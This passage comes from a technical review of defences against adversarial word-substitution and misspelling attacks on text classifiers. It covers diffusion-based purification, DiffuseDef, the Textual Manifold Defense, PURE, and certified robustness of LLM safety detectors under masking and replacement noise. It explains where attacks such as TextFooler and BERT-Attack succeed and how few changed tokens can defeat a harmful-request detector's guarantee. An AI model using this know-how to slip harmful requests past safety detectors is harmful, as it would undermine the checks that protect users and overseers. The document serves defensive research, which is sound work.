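| Clean | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Human errors | 5.3 | 27.5 |
| Both | 26.9 | 24.2 |

Training on either typos or human errors solved most of the problem with that kind of noise but did almost nothing for the other. Training on both worked in French but not in German, where the mixed system scored 5.8 on human errors, worse than the 9.4 of a system trained only on clean text. The averaging of letters may be partly to blame, since Belinkov and Bisk report that a more capable system learned to handle several kinds of noise at once when trained on them.

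Karpukhin and colleagues had more success by training a system on random changes, without any human errors. They left 60% of the training tokens clean and split the rest equally among four changes: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one, or swapping two neighbours. On German text with as many human errors as they could insert, the system's score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half the loss from those errors. It recovered about 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech, while scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

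The choice of noise made a large difference. Deletion alone gained 4.9 points in German, while replacing letters alone lost half a point, even though replacement is the closest letter-level equivalent of a random word swap. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion and insertion help because they change the distances between letters, and note that Belinkov and Bisk had used neither.

Training on random letter changes helped only with spelling errors. It made no real difference on Reddit posts, which depart from standard language in other ways. Karpukhin and colleagues mention "catho" for "catholique", a deliberate abbreviation that random letter changes would hardly ever produce.

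Hauser and colleagues found a similar partial transfer for word swaps. Training on random near-synonyms cut TextFooler's success on news items from 85% to 52%, but they drew those words from the same embeddings that TextFooler uses, with the same similarity threshold. The training cut BERT-Attack's success only from 21% to 19%, even though they had restricted that attack to words above the same threshold.

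Training on one kind of corruption can help a model handle another if the two are similar enough, but nobody can reliably tell in advance whether they are. The translation results come from small systems trained on transcripts of talks. Large language models are trained on text that contains many real misspellings, so they may well generalise further.

A purifier can be trained on the noise it adds. But any altered words that it does not blank out still reach the model that rebuilds the text, which has not been trained to treat them as possibly wrong.

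### Which clean text to restore

Purification assumes that there is a clean input to recover. This is hardly in doubt for an attacked photograph, but for an attacked sentence it depends on whether the attack kept the meaning, and researchers disagree widely about whether attacks do.

Attack designers have mostly found that altered text keeps its meaning for human readers. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, two judges read 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered examples from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their answers for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases for the reviews and 85% for SNLI. They rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Li, Ma and colleagues asked three judges to classify film reviews, and the judges were right about 91% of the originals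 and 85% of the altered ones. On a test of inference between sentences, however, the judges' accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports intermediate figures for a different attack. Annotators saw the same sentiment after a synonym swap in 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples the attack constructed.

In a stricter test, Morris and colleagues showed ten people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker also found more errors in half of TextFooler's altered texts than in their originals.

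For each of four attacks, Hauser and colleagues collected 100 individual swaps. They showed each swap to five people in an 11-word fragment of the text and asked how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average score | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of attacks that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
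| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is an estimate. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If a share p of swaps is valid, they estimate that an attack with i swaps has a pⁱ chance of being valid, and they average this chance over the numbers of swaps that the attacks made. With p = 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and an attack with three has a 1.4% chance.

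This treats the swaps in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is wrong. They argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably lower, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But the share could also be higher if some texts offer good synonyms throughout and others offer none, because valid swaps would then cluster together. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all valid or all invalid, roughly 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, which is still a small minority. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, likewise found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce a large fraction of words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

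Much of the disagreement comes from what raters were asked. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both point out that people tend to call two long texts similar if only a few words differ, whichever words those are. The attack designers also asked whether the category stayed the same, but a review can change considerably in meaning and still be favourable. Most of TextFooler's film-review sentences therefore still count as adversarial examples, though many don't meet the stricter standard set by *Is BERT Really Robust?*

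Attack designers acknowledge that some of their word substitutions change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. *Is BERT Really Robust?* lists substitutions that make a sentence nonsensical ("One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money"), introduce grammatical errors, or change the right answer. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or irrelevant words. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) claims at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler with a success rate above 90%, but acknowledges that some of its candidate words are not synonyms.

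Attacks can use better substitutes, but they then succeed much less often. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. A good part of the damage that text purifiers have to repair therefore comes from substitutions that a careful reader would reject. Defenders still have to handle these texts, because attackers don't have to meet the stricter standard.

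It is often unclear how a purifier should handle changes to words. TextFooler changed a reviewer's "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. Some readers might switch too. In another review, "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" became "a story pompous enough". Researchers count a purifier as successful if the classifier then gives its original answer, which here means treating "pompous" as praise or replacing it. A purifier that did this reliably would do the same to a review whose author meant "pompous".

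## Gaussian noise added to word vectors

Because embeddings are lists of numbers, a defender can try to copy the image method directly. The purifier looks up the embedding of each token, adds Gaussian noise to all of them, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and rounds each resulting vector to the nearest token in the vocabulary. The result is ordinary text that any classifier can take as input.

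Early diffusion models for text also added Gaussian noise to embeddings, and *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three problems with this. Denoising can pass through regions that correspond to no token, rounding introduces errors, and a small shift in a vector can greatly change the meaning. For the simplest kind of vector, one can calculate exactly how noise and rounding affect a word.

### Rounding with a vocabulary of 50,000

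A one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token it represents and a 0 everywhere else. Rounding a noisy vector to the nearest one-hot vector means picking the token with the largest entry.

Suppose a defender adds noise of spread σ to every entry and rounds straight away. The attacker's token survives if its own entry, which is 1 plus some noise, is still larger than the other 49,999, which now contain only noise. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion Duality*, give a general formula for this. With 50,000 tokens, the probability of survival is

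∫ φ(z − 1/σ) · Φ(z)^49,999 dz,

where φ is the bell curve of spread 1 and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from it falls below z. Evaluating the integral numerically gives these figures:

| σ | Share of tokens changed | Expected changes in a 40-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 9 |
| 0.24 | 52% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 39 |

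The share of tokens misread rises steeply with σ because the largest noise value among 50,000 entries varies little. About 98% of the time, it lies between 3.7 and 5 standard deviations above zero. The token's own entry lies 1/σ standard deviations above zero, give or take one. At σ = 0.15 that is 6.7 standard deviations, which is nearly always enough to exceed every other entry. At σ = 0.5 it is 2, and more than a thousand other entries typically exceed that by chance.

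Gaussian noise on one-hot word vectors isn't much use for purification at either low or high levels. Low noise leaves "gendarmerie" intact, and high noise replaces it with a random token. All 49,999 other tokens are equally likely, so "police" is no more probable than "teaspoon". Noise levels in between leave some words untouched and replace others at random. DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 has a spread of about 0.34 relative to the picture. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the same spread on one-hot vectors would change about 89% of the tokens.

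Sahoo and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise to one-hot vectors and then rounding produces exactly uniform replacement noise, which replaces each token with some probability β by a random other token. So a defender who rounds immediately gains nothing over one who replaces words at random. *A Unification of Discrete, Gaussian, and Simplicial Diffusion* (2025) shows that if many copies of a token each undergo random replacement, their average behaves more and more like a vector with Gaussian noise as the number of copies grows.

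A denoiser can use the noised vectors directly, and they contain more information than the tokens they would be rounded to. Suppose an observer knows that the token before noising was either "police" or "gendarmerie" and has to choose between them. The two one-hot vectors are √2/σ standard deviations apart, so at σ = 0.5 the observer would be wrong only 8% of the time, although rounding would give a different token 98% of the time. But this information is about the attacker's word, so using it well tends to restore that word. An image denoiser that leaves part of the perturbation in place still returns a slightly different picture, whereas a text denoiser that restores "gendarmerie" returns that part of the attack unchanged.

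### Embeddings that place synonyms close together

One-hot vectors make every pair of words equally distant, but learned embeddings tend to put related words near one another. If two words are a distance d apart, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the first word closer to the second than to its own starting point with probability 1 − Φ(d/(2σ)). With σ = 0.2, this is 0.02% for words 1.4 apart and 11% for words 0.5 apart. Moderate noise could therefore swap near-synonyms but rarely unrelated words.

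Adding Gaussian noise to word vectors would help against TextFooler, whose replacements have embeddings close to the originals, so the noise would only have to move a vector a short distance to restore the original word. It would help less against BERT-Attack, which doesn't choose candidates by embedding distance, and hardly at all against a misspelling that splits a word into unrelated tokens. The noise might also turn "good" into "bad", since words that fit the same sentences may have similar embeddings.

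Whether synonyms stay close also depends on how the diffusion model gets its embeddings. Most models learn them together with the denoiser. Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues (2026), in *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data*, give the usual training objective, which they trace to work from 2022. For a text w with embeddings E(w), the model minimises the average of

‖E(w) − x̂(√α · E(w) + √(1 − α) · ε, t)‖² − log p(w | E(w)).

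Here α and ε have the same roles as in DiffPure's formula, and x̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the clean embeddings. The first term is the denoising error. Giving every token the same embedding would minimize this term, because the denoiser would then always be right, but the embeddings would be useless. The second term prevents this by rewarding embeddings from which the model can identify the word, which pushes the embeddings apart.

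Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that embeddings spread out when trained with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards the model for giving the correct token a high probability. They spread so far that noise makes tokens unreadable at almost the same rate as it does for one-hot vectors, which brings back the steep step in the table.

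A defender could use ready-made embeddings instead, as some text diffusion models do. That may weaken the denoiser. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) identifies learnable embeddings as the main reason its model improved, although the best embeddings for generating text may not be the best for purifying it.

### What text diffusion models have shown

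Researchers built these models to write text, but a purifier would use the same reverse process, starting partway through. Shabalin and colleagues studied where that process goes wrong in a toy language with 16 tokens and sequences of eight. Only 16,384 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible sequences obey its rules. The language is small enough to compute the best possible denoiser exactly. That denoiser always produced a valid sequence, while a trained one did so 79% of the time.

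The successful and failed runs looked alike while the noise was heavy and began to diverge with 40–50% of the process left. Around that point, the noised data separate into clusters around the valid sequences. If a run ends up between clusters, the model receives an input unlike any it was trained on and often can't recover. According to Shabalin and colleagues, small errors rarely cause this problem for images because the probability of noised images changes smoothly, without gaps between clusters.

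One of their experiments resembles purification. They stopped runs partway and continued each one several times with different random noise. When 5% of the process remained, extra attempts did not help, because the sequence was already nearly complete. When 40% or more remained, nearly every run produced at least one valid sequence, given enough attempts. This suggests that light noise will seldom change a wrong word, and that a purifier would need to add enough noise to allow different words to be chosen. The percentages probably don't carry over to a vocabulary of 50,000.

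Davis and colleagues explain this sensitivity mathematically. An ideal denoiser predicts the probability-weighted average of the clean vectors that could have produced a noised one. The variable γ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. If several words are still plausible late in the process, the denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input grows without limit as γ approaches 1, in proportion to γ/(1 − γ)². For smoothly distributed data, such as data that follow a bell curve, the sensitivity stays below 1/γ. With text, a very small error near the end can therefore switch the prediction to another word.

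They also found that the model has trouble identifying the token under the noise, because the noise is much larger than the token's one-hot vector. In a vector with 50,000 entries, noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 has a length of about 54, while a one-hot vector has a length of 1.

At some Gaussian noise levels, nearly every token stays readable, which makes denoising trivial. At others, almost none do, so the denoiser has no context to work from. Hybrid models provide context at any noise level by showing the denoiser some tokens without noise. In one called CANDI, each position carries Gaussian noise until a randomly chosen time and then shows the clean token. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes this as separating discrete from continuous corruption.

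Davis and colleagues compared several designs on TinyGSM, a task in which models write short Python programs to solve school maths problems. All the models in this table had the same amount of training:

| Model | Type of noise | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-hot model | Gaussian | 4.4% |
| DoubleCat | Gaussian, plus a second continuous corruption | 16.0% |
| Masked diffusion | Masking | 28.3% |
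| SemiCat | DoubleCat's noise, with some tokens revealed | 32.9% |
| Uniform diffusion | Random replacement | 33.7% |

With longer training, larger batches and a better way of generating the answer, SemiCat reached 49.9%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the discrete models' scores because those come from the shorter training. A larger version of SemiCat, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat discrete diffusion on four of six tests.

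Other results from 2026 suggest that the gap between Gaussian and discrete diffusion on text is closing. Sahoo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Gaussian diffusion did worse. *LangFlow* (2026) claims to generate better text than the best discrete diffusion models of the same size, though its output is less varied than that of some of them. Both kinds still do worse than ordinary autoregressive models. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* reports that its continuous model needs about 20 times as much computation as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well.

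Continuous noise therefore no longer seems unsuitable for generating text. But these comparisons measure how well a model writes or predicts text, and a purifier also has to replace the attacker's words while keeping the rest. A better denoiser doesn't remove the basic difficulty that noise on one-hot vectors hides "gendarmerie" and "phishing" equally well.

### DiffuseDef: denoising inside the classifier

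A defender who only needs the right label can skip rounding altogether. A typical text classifier consists of an encoder, such as BERT, and a small final layer that chooses the category. For each token, the encoder produces a hidden state, a vector that reflects the surrounding words as well as the token itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, clean these hidden states before the final layer reads them. Their method works as follows:

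1. The encoder reads the text, attacked or not, and produces the hidden states.
2. The defence makes ten copies and adds different Gaussian noise to each.
3. A small network, trained to predict noise in the hidden states of clean text, denoises each copy in five steps.
4. The defence averages the ten results, and the final layer classifies the average.

On AG News, an undefended BERT classifier had 10.2% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word embeddings, raised this to 54.7%, and adding DiffuseDef raised it to 84.5%, while clean accuracy barely changed.

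DiffuseDef resembles DiffPure, but its initial noise is too small to drown out the perturbation. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, which gives it a length of about 0.28 on one of BERT's 768-number hidden states. The average distance between the hidden states of clean and attacked texts was 12.5. Even across all the hidden states of a 50-token text, the initial noise would have a length of only about 2.

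The method is closer to COUP, the image purifier that skips the forward noise. The method adds one step of noise and then removes five, so it treats the attacked hidden states as if they were already noisy. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested how much each part contributes to the 84.5% accuracy. Without denoising, accuracy fell to 57.1%, hardly better than adversarial training alone. Without averaging, it fell to 64.2%. Removing adversarial training had the smallest effect, lowering accuracy to 80.3%.

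DiffuseDef reduced the distance between clean and attacked hidden states only from 12.5 to 10.7. Much of the perturbation apparently remains, as in image purification, but the classifier gets far more answers right. With DiffuseDef, fewer texts contain a single word whose deletion changes the scores sharply. TextFooler relies on finding such words, which may partly explain the improvement. The average number of queries needed on AG News rose from 426 with FreeLB++ to 877 with DiffuseDef.

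Attacks that use the model's gradients, and so don't depend on deleting words, lowered accuracy more. T-PGD reduced it to 59.4% on AG News and 50.3% on IMDb, and SemAttack reduced it to 28.2% on IMDb. These figures were still well above the 19.6%, 15.5% and 3.4% for FreeLB++ alone.

The method adds substantial computation, but less than defences that run the whole model on every copy. Li, Zhou and colleagues put the method at 267 billion operations per text, compared with 46 billion for BERT alone and 459 billion for running BERT ten times.

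### The Textual Manifold Defense: replacing the vector

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) applies the idea behind Defense-GAN to text without adding noise to the input. An encoder represents the whole text as one vector. A generator trained on the vectors of ordinary texts produces several candidate vectors, and the classifier receives the one closest to the original vector.

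The method assumes that an attack moves a text's vector away from those of ordinary texts, even when the altered text reads normally, as it often does after a substitution attack. To test this, Nguyen and Luu measured the distance from each text's vector to the nearest one their generator proposed. On IMDb, texts altered by BERT-Attack were clearly farther away than clean texts, but texts with the same share of words swapped for random synonyms were not. So the vectors were unusual because of the particular replacements the attack selected, not because words had been replaced.

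The result may arise partly because an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes. An encoder trained for classification tends to gather the texts of each category into a cluster. When the attack stops, the text's vector has only just crossed the boundary between clusters, where few ordinary texts lie.

Another of Nguyen and Luu's tests fits this explanation. They designed the generator to produce separate clusters of vectors, with a discrete code that selects the cluster. When they replaced it with one that can also produce vectors in the gaps between clusters, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDb fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. The replacement can imitate the attacked vectors, so it offers almost no protection. Accuracy also fell slightly when the search for a close match went beyond a certain number of candidates, and refining the candidates with gradient descent lowered it too.

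This defence is vulnerable because it uses the attacked vector to choose the cluster. If the attack has moved the vector far enough into the wrong category, the defence will replace it with a typical example of that category, and the error will remain.

### PURE: removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, use neither noise nor a generative model. Their method, PURE, works on the token vectors X from the encoder's last layer. For each text it finds the direction v₁ that accounts for the largest share of these vectors' size, known as the top principal component, and subtracts it:

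X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

It then combines the remaining vectors into one using an attention step with no trainable parameters. Wang and colleagues observe that very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction. They hypothesise that attackers exploit this, and that a more even spread of directions leaves fewer weak spots.

Their own tests only partly support that explanation. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 6.3% without a defence. It rose to 10.3% with the dominant direction removed, 16.1% with the attention step alone, and 30.4% with both. Removing the dominant direction evidently helps mostly when combined with the attention step.

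PURE also involves randomness, although it adds no noise to the text. It estimates v₁ with random projections to save time, so the result varies a little. When v₁ was calculated exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, a paraphrase detection task on which an undefended model scores 2.3%. Wang and colleagues speculate that the unpredictability makes attacks harder to construct, which would be the same effect that critics suspect in image purifiers. But the exact version also did worse on clean MRPC sentences (75.8% against 82.2%), so it may simply have trained less well.

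PURE adds about 10% to the time needed to classify a text, but it works less well on newer types of model. On Qwen2.5, an autoregressive language model, removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues did not test any model with more than a billion parameters or any attack newer than 2021.

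### What these defences give up

The following figures are for BERT classifiers without and with each defence. DiffuseDef's include adversarial training.

| Defence | Test data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuseDef | AG News | 94.4% → 94.8% | 10.2% → 84.5% |
| DiffuseDef | IMDb | 93.3% → 94.4% | 7.7% → 82.1% |
| Textual Manifold Defense | AG News | 94.4% → 94.3% | 27.9% → 50.0% |
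| Textual Manifold Defense | IMDb | 92.2% → 92.2% | 2.3% → 44.2% |
| PURE | SST-2 | 92.1% → 90.9% | 6.3% → 30.4% |
| PURE | MRPC | 84.4% → 82.2% | 2.3% → 17.2% |

Ranking the methods by these numbers would be risky. The tests of DiffuseDef and the Textual Manifold Defense reportedly followed the same rules for the attacker, but undefended BERT scored 10.2% on AG News in one and 27.9% in the other. PURE's tests used different datasets and TextFooler's default settings.

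To get these gains, the defender gives up the cleaned text. A reviewer of the Wiltshire item could not check whether the purifier had treated "deception battalion" as "fraud squad", and could not pass a repaired version to another program. Also, only the classifier that produced the cleaned vectors can use them. If the defender switches encoders, DiffuseDef needs a new denoiser and the Textual Manifold Defense needs a new generator.

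All three methods require access to the classifier's internal vectors, which a defender doesn't have if a company offers the model only through an online interface. The Textual Manifold Defense can be added to a classifier that is already trained, and so can DiffuseDef, if the defender accepts somewhat lower accuracy without adversarial training. PURE requires retraining the classifier with the new component in place.

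Purifying hidden states after the encoder has an advantage with misspellings that change the number of tokens, because the purifier doesn't have to restore the original tokens. It only has to produce vectors that lead to the right category. On AG News, DiffuseDef was 86.0% accurate under TextBugger, an attack whose changes include misspellings, and slightly less accurate under TextFooler.

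## Random masking, replacement and deletion: how much noise a sentence can bear

Instead of adding noise to word vectors, a defender can add it to the tokens themselves. Researchers have mostly used masking noise, which blanks tokens out, and uniform replacement noise, the kind that rounding noisy one-hot vectors also produces. If xᵢ is the token at position i, zᵢ is what the noise leaves there, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then:

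- Masking: zᵢ = xᵢ with probability 1 − β, and zᵢ is a blank with probability β.
- Uniform replacement: zᵢ = xᵢ with probability 1 − β, and zᵢ is any particular other token with probability α = β/(|V| − 1).

Each position gets its own independent draw. With β = 0.25 and 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, α is about 0.000005.

Both kinds of noise bring attacked texts closer to clean ones, as Theorem 3.1 shows for images. This follows from the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same random procedure to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. But in text, the noise hides the meaning about as fast as it hides the attack. If the attacker has altered d words and k other words carry the meaning, masking hides all the altered words with probability β^d and all the words that carry the meaning with probability β^k.

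In the Wiltshire item, the attacker altered four words. Suppose that any one of three others ("e-mail", "scam" and "phishing") is enough for the classifier to label the item as science, and that each word is a single token.

| β | All four altered words hidden | All three telling words hidden | Altered words hidden, a telling word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 13% | 5% |
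| 0.75 | 32% | 42% | 18% |
| 0.83 | 47% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 73% | 18% |

The defender wants the outcome in the last column, but even the best noise level produces it in only a fifth of the noised copies. When a sentence has as many telling words as altered ones, no value of β produces that outcome in more than a quarter of the copies.

Masking often works better than this in practice, because it may not have to hide every altered word. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, observe that a classifier often recovers the right answer once some of the altered words are gone. At β = 0.25, masking hides at least one of the four altered words in 68% of copies. But a defender can't count on that being enough, since a different attack might still work after losing a word or two.

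### A guarantee for masked text

In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many noised copies of an input, runs the model on each, and averages the answers. This averaged answer is guaranteed to stay the same under any attack that makes no more than a certain number of changes, called the certified radius.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, work out such guarantees for safety detectors, which are language models that label a request as safe or unsafe. Let p_A be the share of noised copies of a harmful request that the detector flags, and p_adv the share it flags after an attacker has changed d tokens. With masking noise,

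p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

The argument takes three steps:

1. With probability β^d, the noise hides all d changed positions. The original and the attacked request then produce the same noised copies, and the detector treats them the same way.
2. In the other copies, at least one changed position is visible. In the worst case, the detector flags every such copy of the original and none of the attacked request.
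3. The attack can therefore lower the flagged share by at most 1 − β^d.

The guarantee holds for any detector that reads only the noised copy, so it also covers a purifier that rebuilds each copy before the detector reads it. Chen and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible from p_A alone.

If the detector raises the alarm whenever the flagged share reaches a threshold τ, the certified radius is the largest whole number d that satisfies

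d ≤ log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β.

Even for a perfect detector, with p_A = 1, the result depends heavily on β and τ:

| β | Changes allowed at τ = 0.5 | Changes allowed at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 94 |

At a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to an ordinary majority vote, masking a quarter of the tokens provides no guarantee against even one changed token. Chen and colleagues use the lower threshold.

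The corresponding formula for Gaussian noise on images is

p_adv ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where d is now the length of the perturbation and Φ is again the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. Chen and colleagues derive both formulas in the same way. For every possible noised copy, they divide its probability under the attacked input by its probability under the original. The worst possible detector is right on the copies with the lowest ratios, until these make up the share p_A. With masking, the ratio is either 0 or 1, because a copy that shows one of the original tokens at a changed position can't have come from the attacked text. With Gaussian noise, the ratio varies smoothly, and for a small perturbation it is close to 1 for nearly all copies.

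A small change to an image therefore barely lowers the guaranteed share. If p_A is 0.9 and the attacker moves one colour value by one step out of 255, the share falls to 0.896 at the noise level that DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10. Changing one token lowers the share by 1 − β, from 0.9 to 0.15 if β is 0.25 and to zero if β is 0.1.

Images have much less of an advantage over text against attacks of realistic size. An attacker who moves all 3,072 colour values by 8 steps creates a perturbation about ten times as long as σ, and at that length the Gaussian formula guarantees nothing for images either. With p_A = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives a radius of about 0.25σ, which at DiffPure's noise level is a fifth of a step in every colour value. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that image defenders can achieve large radii even with these values. DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack is far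 better than its noise alone could guarantee, so the guarantees can't fully explain why purification works better on images.

### Replacement noise and the size of the vocabulary

At equal p_A, uniform replacement noise gives a guarantee at least as strong as masking does, provided that β is at most 1 − 1/|V|. Chen and colleagues prove this by converting masking noise into replacement noise. They fill each blank in a masked text with a random token, then redraw a tiny share of the visible tokens, α/(1 − β), at random. The result has exactly the same distribution as replacement noise, and neither step requires knowing the original text. A copy with replacement noise therefore contains no more information about the original than a masked copy does, so an attack can't change the outcome any more than it could under masking.

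Replacement gives a slightly stronger guarantee than masking because its noise can produce the attacker's word by chance, with probability α. A masked copy that contains that word must have come from the attacked text. As the vocabulary grows, α shrinks towards zero and the two guarantees converge. With 50,257 tokens and a β = 0.25 chance of noise at each token, one changed token can lower the share of noisy copies that are flagged by up to 0.75 under masking and 0.749995 under replacement.

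Chen and colleagues computed the radii for masking and replacement at six values of p_A for each of two noise levels, and the two radii differed in only one case. At β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754, the radius is two changes for replacement and one for masking, but increasing p_A by less than 0.00001 would raise the masking radius to two.

When p_A is exactly 1, masking guarantees a flagged share of β^d, while replacement guarantees a share of 1 against any number of changes. Chen and colleagues liken the replacement result to Gaussian noise, which also gives an unlimited radius in that case. But replacement noise can turn any text into any other of the same length, so a detector with p_A = 1 would have to flag every possible text of that length, which no useful detector does.

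The theorem compares masking and random replacement at the same p_A, but their values rarely match in practice. A model reconstructing the text can see which tokens were masked, but it has to guess which were replaced. With a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average certified radius was 1.82 tokens with masking and 1.54 with replacement.

### Guarantees for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues tested these guarantees on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. They set β to 0.1 and sampled a million noised copies of each request to estimate p_A. The tests took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

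They also estimated how large a radius could sensibly be. For each request, they marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would leave no harmful meaning. If that set has K tokens, an attacker who removes all of them has a harmless request, so a reader's verdict can hold for at most K − 1 changes. Chen and colleagues call this the Human Bound. The averages for four detectors were as follows, with the last row showing SmoothLLM, a defence that replaces random characters instead of tokens:

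| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Human Bound (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, in tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Replacement, in tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM, in characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

With replacement noise, the GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is close to the Human Bound of 2.12. The bound is rough because the researchers marked the requests themselves, without independent annotators. A detector can exceed it by flagging requests that are no longer harmful, as one configuration did with a radius of 2.76. Radii measured in characters look larger, but swapping "police" for "gendarmerie" changes more than four characters.

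These results depend on the very low threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The detector raises an alarm about a prompt if it would flag more than about one in 22,000 of the prompt's noised copies. To choose this value, Chen and colleagues ran the detector on a set of harmless prompts, using 100,000 noised copies of each. It flagged none, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for each prompt. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish how often the detector would flag harmless prompts in general.

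With such a guarantee, a purifier that reads one noised copy of each prompt would be sure to catch only about one in 22,000 attacked requests. To benefit from the guarantee, the defender has to run the detector on tens of thousands of noised copies of every prompt.

The guarantee soon disappears at higher thresholds. Across three of the detectors, the average radius with masking was 1.64 at the threshold used, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01, and zero at 0.1 and 0.5. Replacement noise gave nearly the same figures. This is unavoidable under the formula, because with β = 0.1, one changed token leaves a guaranteed share of at most 0.1, even for a perfect detector.

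In the tests with Llama-3-8B, raising β reduced the average radius with masking from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 1.44 at 0.25, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.9. Although a higher β increases β^d, it also hides more of the tokens that make the request recognisable, so p_A falls.

Chen and colleagues put this limit into a formula. If the detector can't flag a copy in which all K critical tokens are hidden, then p_A is at most 1 − β^K. They call the resulting limit on the radius the Bayesian Bound. Putting that value of p_A into the masking guarantee shows that the defender needs

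β^d − β^K ≥ τ.

The number of changed words, d, must be smaller than the number of telling words, K, whatever the noise level β. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 makes the requirement much stricter. Even at the best β, a text needs at least five telling words to withstand one changed word, and about 4.4 per changed word when many words are changed. These figures assume that the model always answers correctly when at least one telling word is visible, and never does when none is.

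### Longer texts

A text with more critical tokens should therefore tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each AdvBench request up to five times, which multiplies the number of critical tokens. They again used Llama-3-8B and computed the Bayesian Bound for replacement noise with β = 0.25.

| Times the request appears | Masking, β = 0.1 | Masking, β = 0.25 | Replacement, β = 0.25 | Bayesian Bound | Human Bound |
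|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

Longer texts tolerated more noise, with β = 0.1 working better for single requests and β = 0.25 for repeated ones. But the radius didn't grow in proportion to the amount of evidence. The gap between the Human Bound and the Bayesian Bound grew from 0.02 to 6.64.

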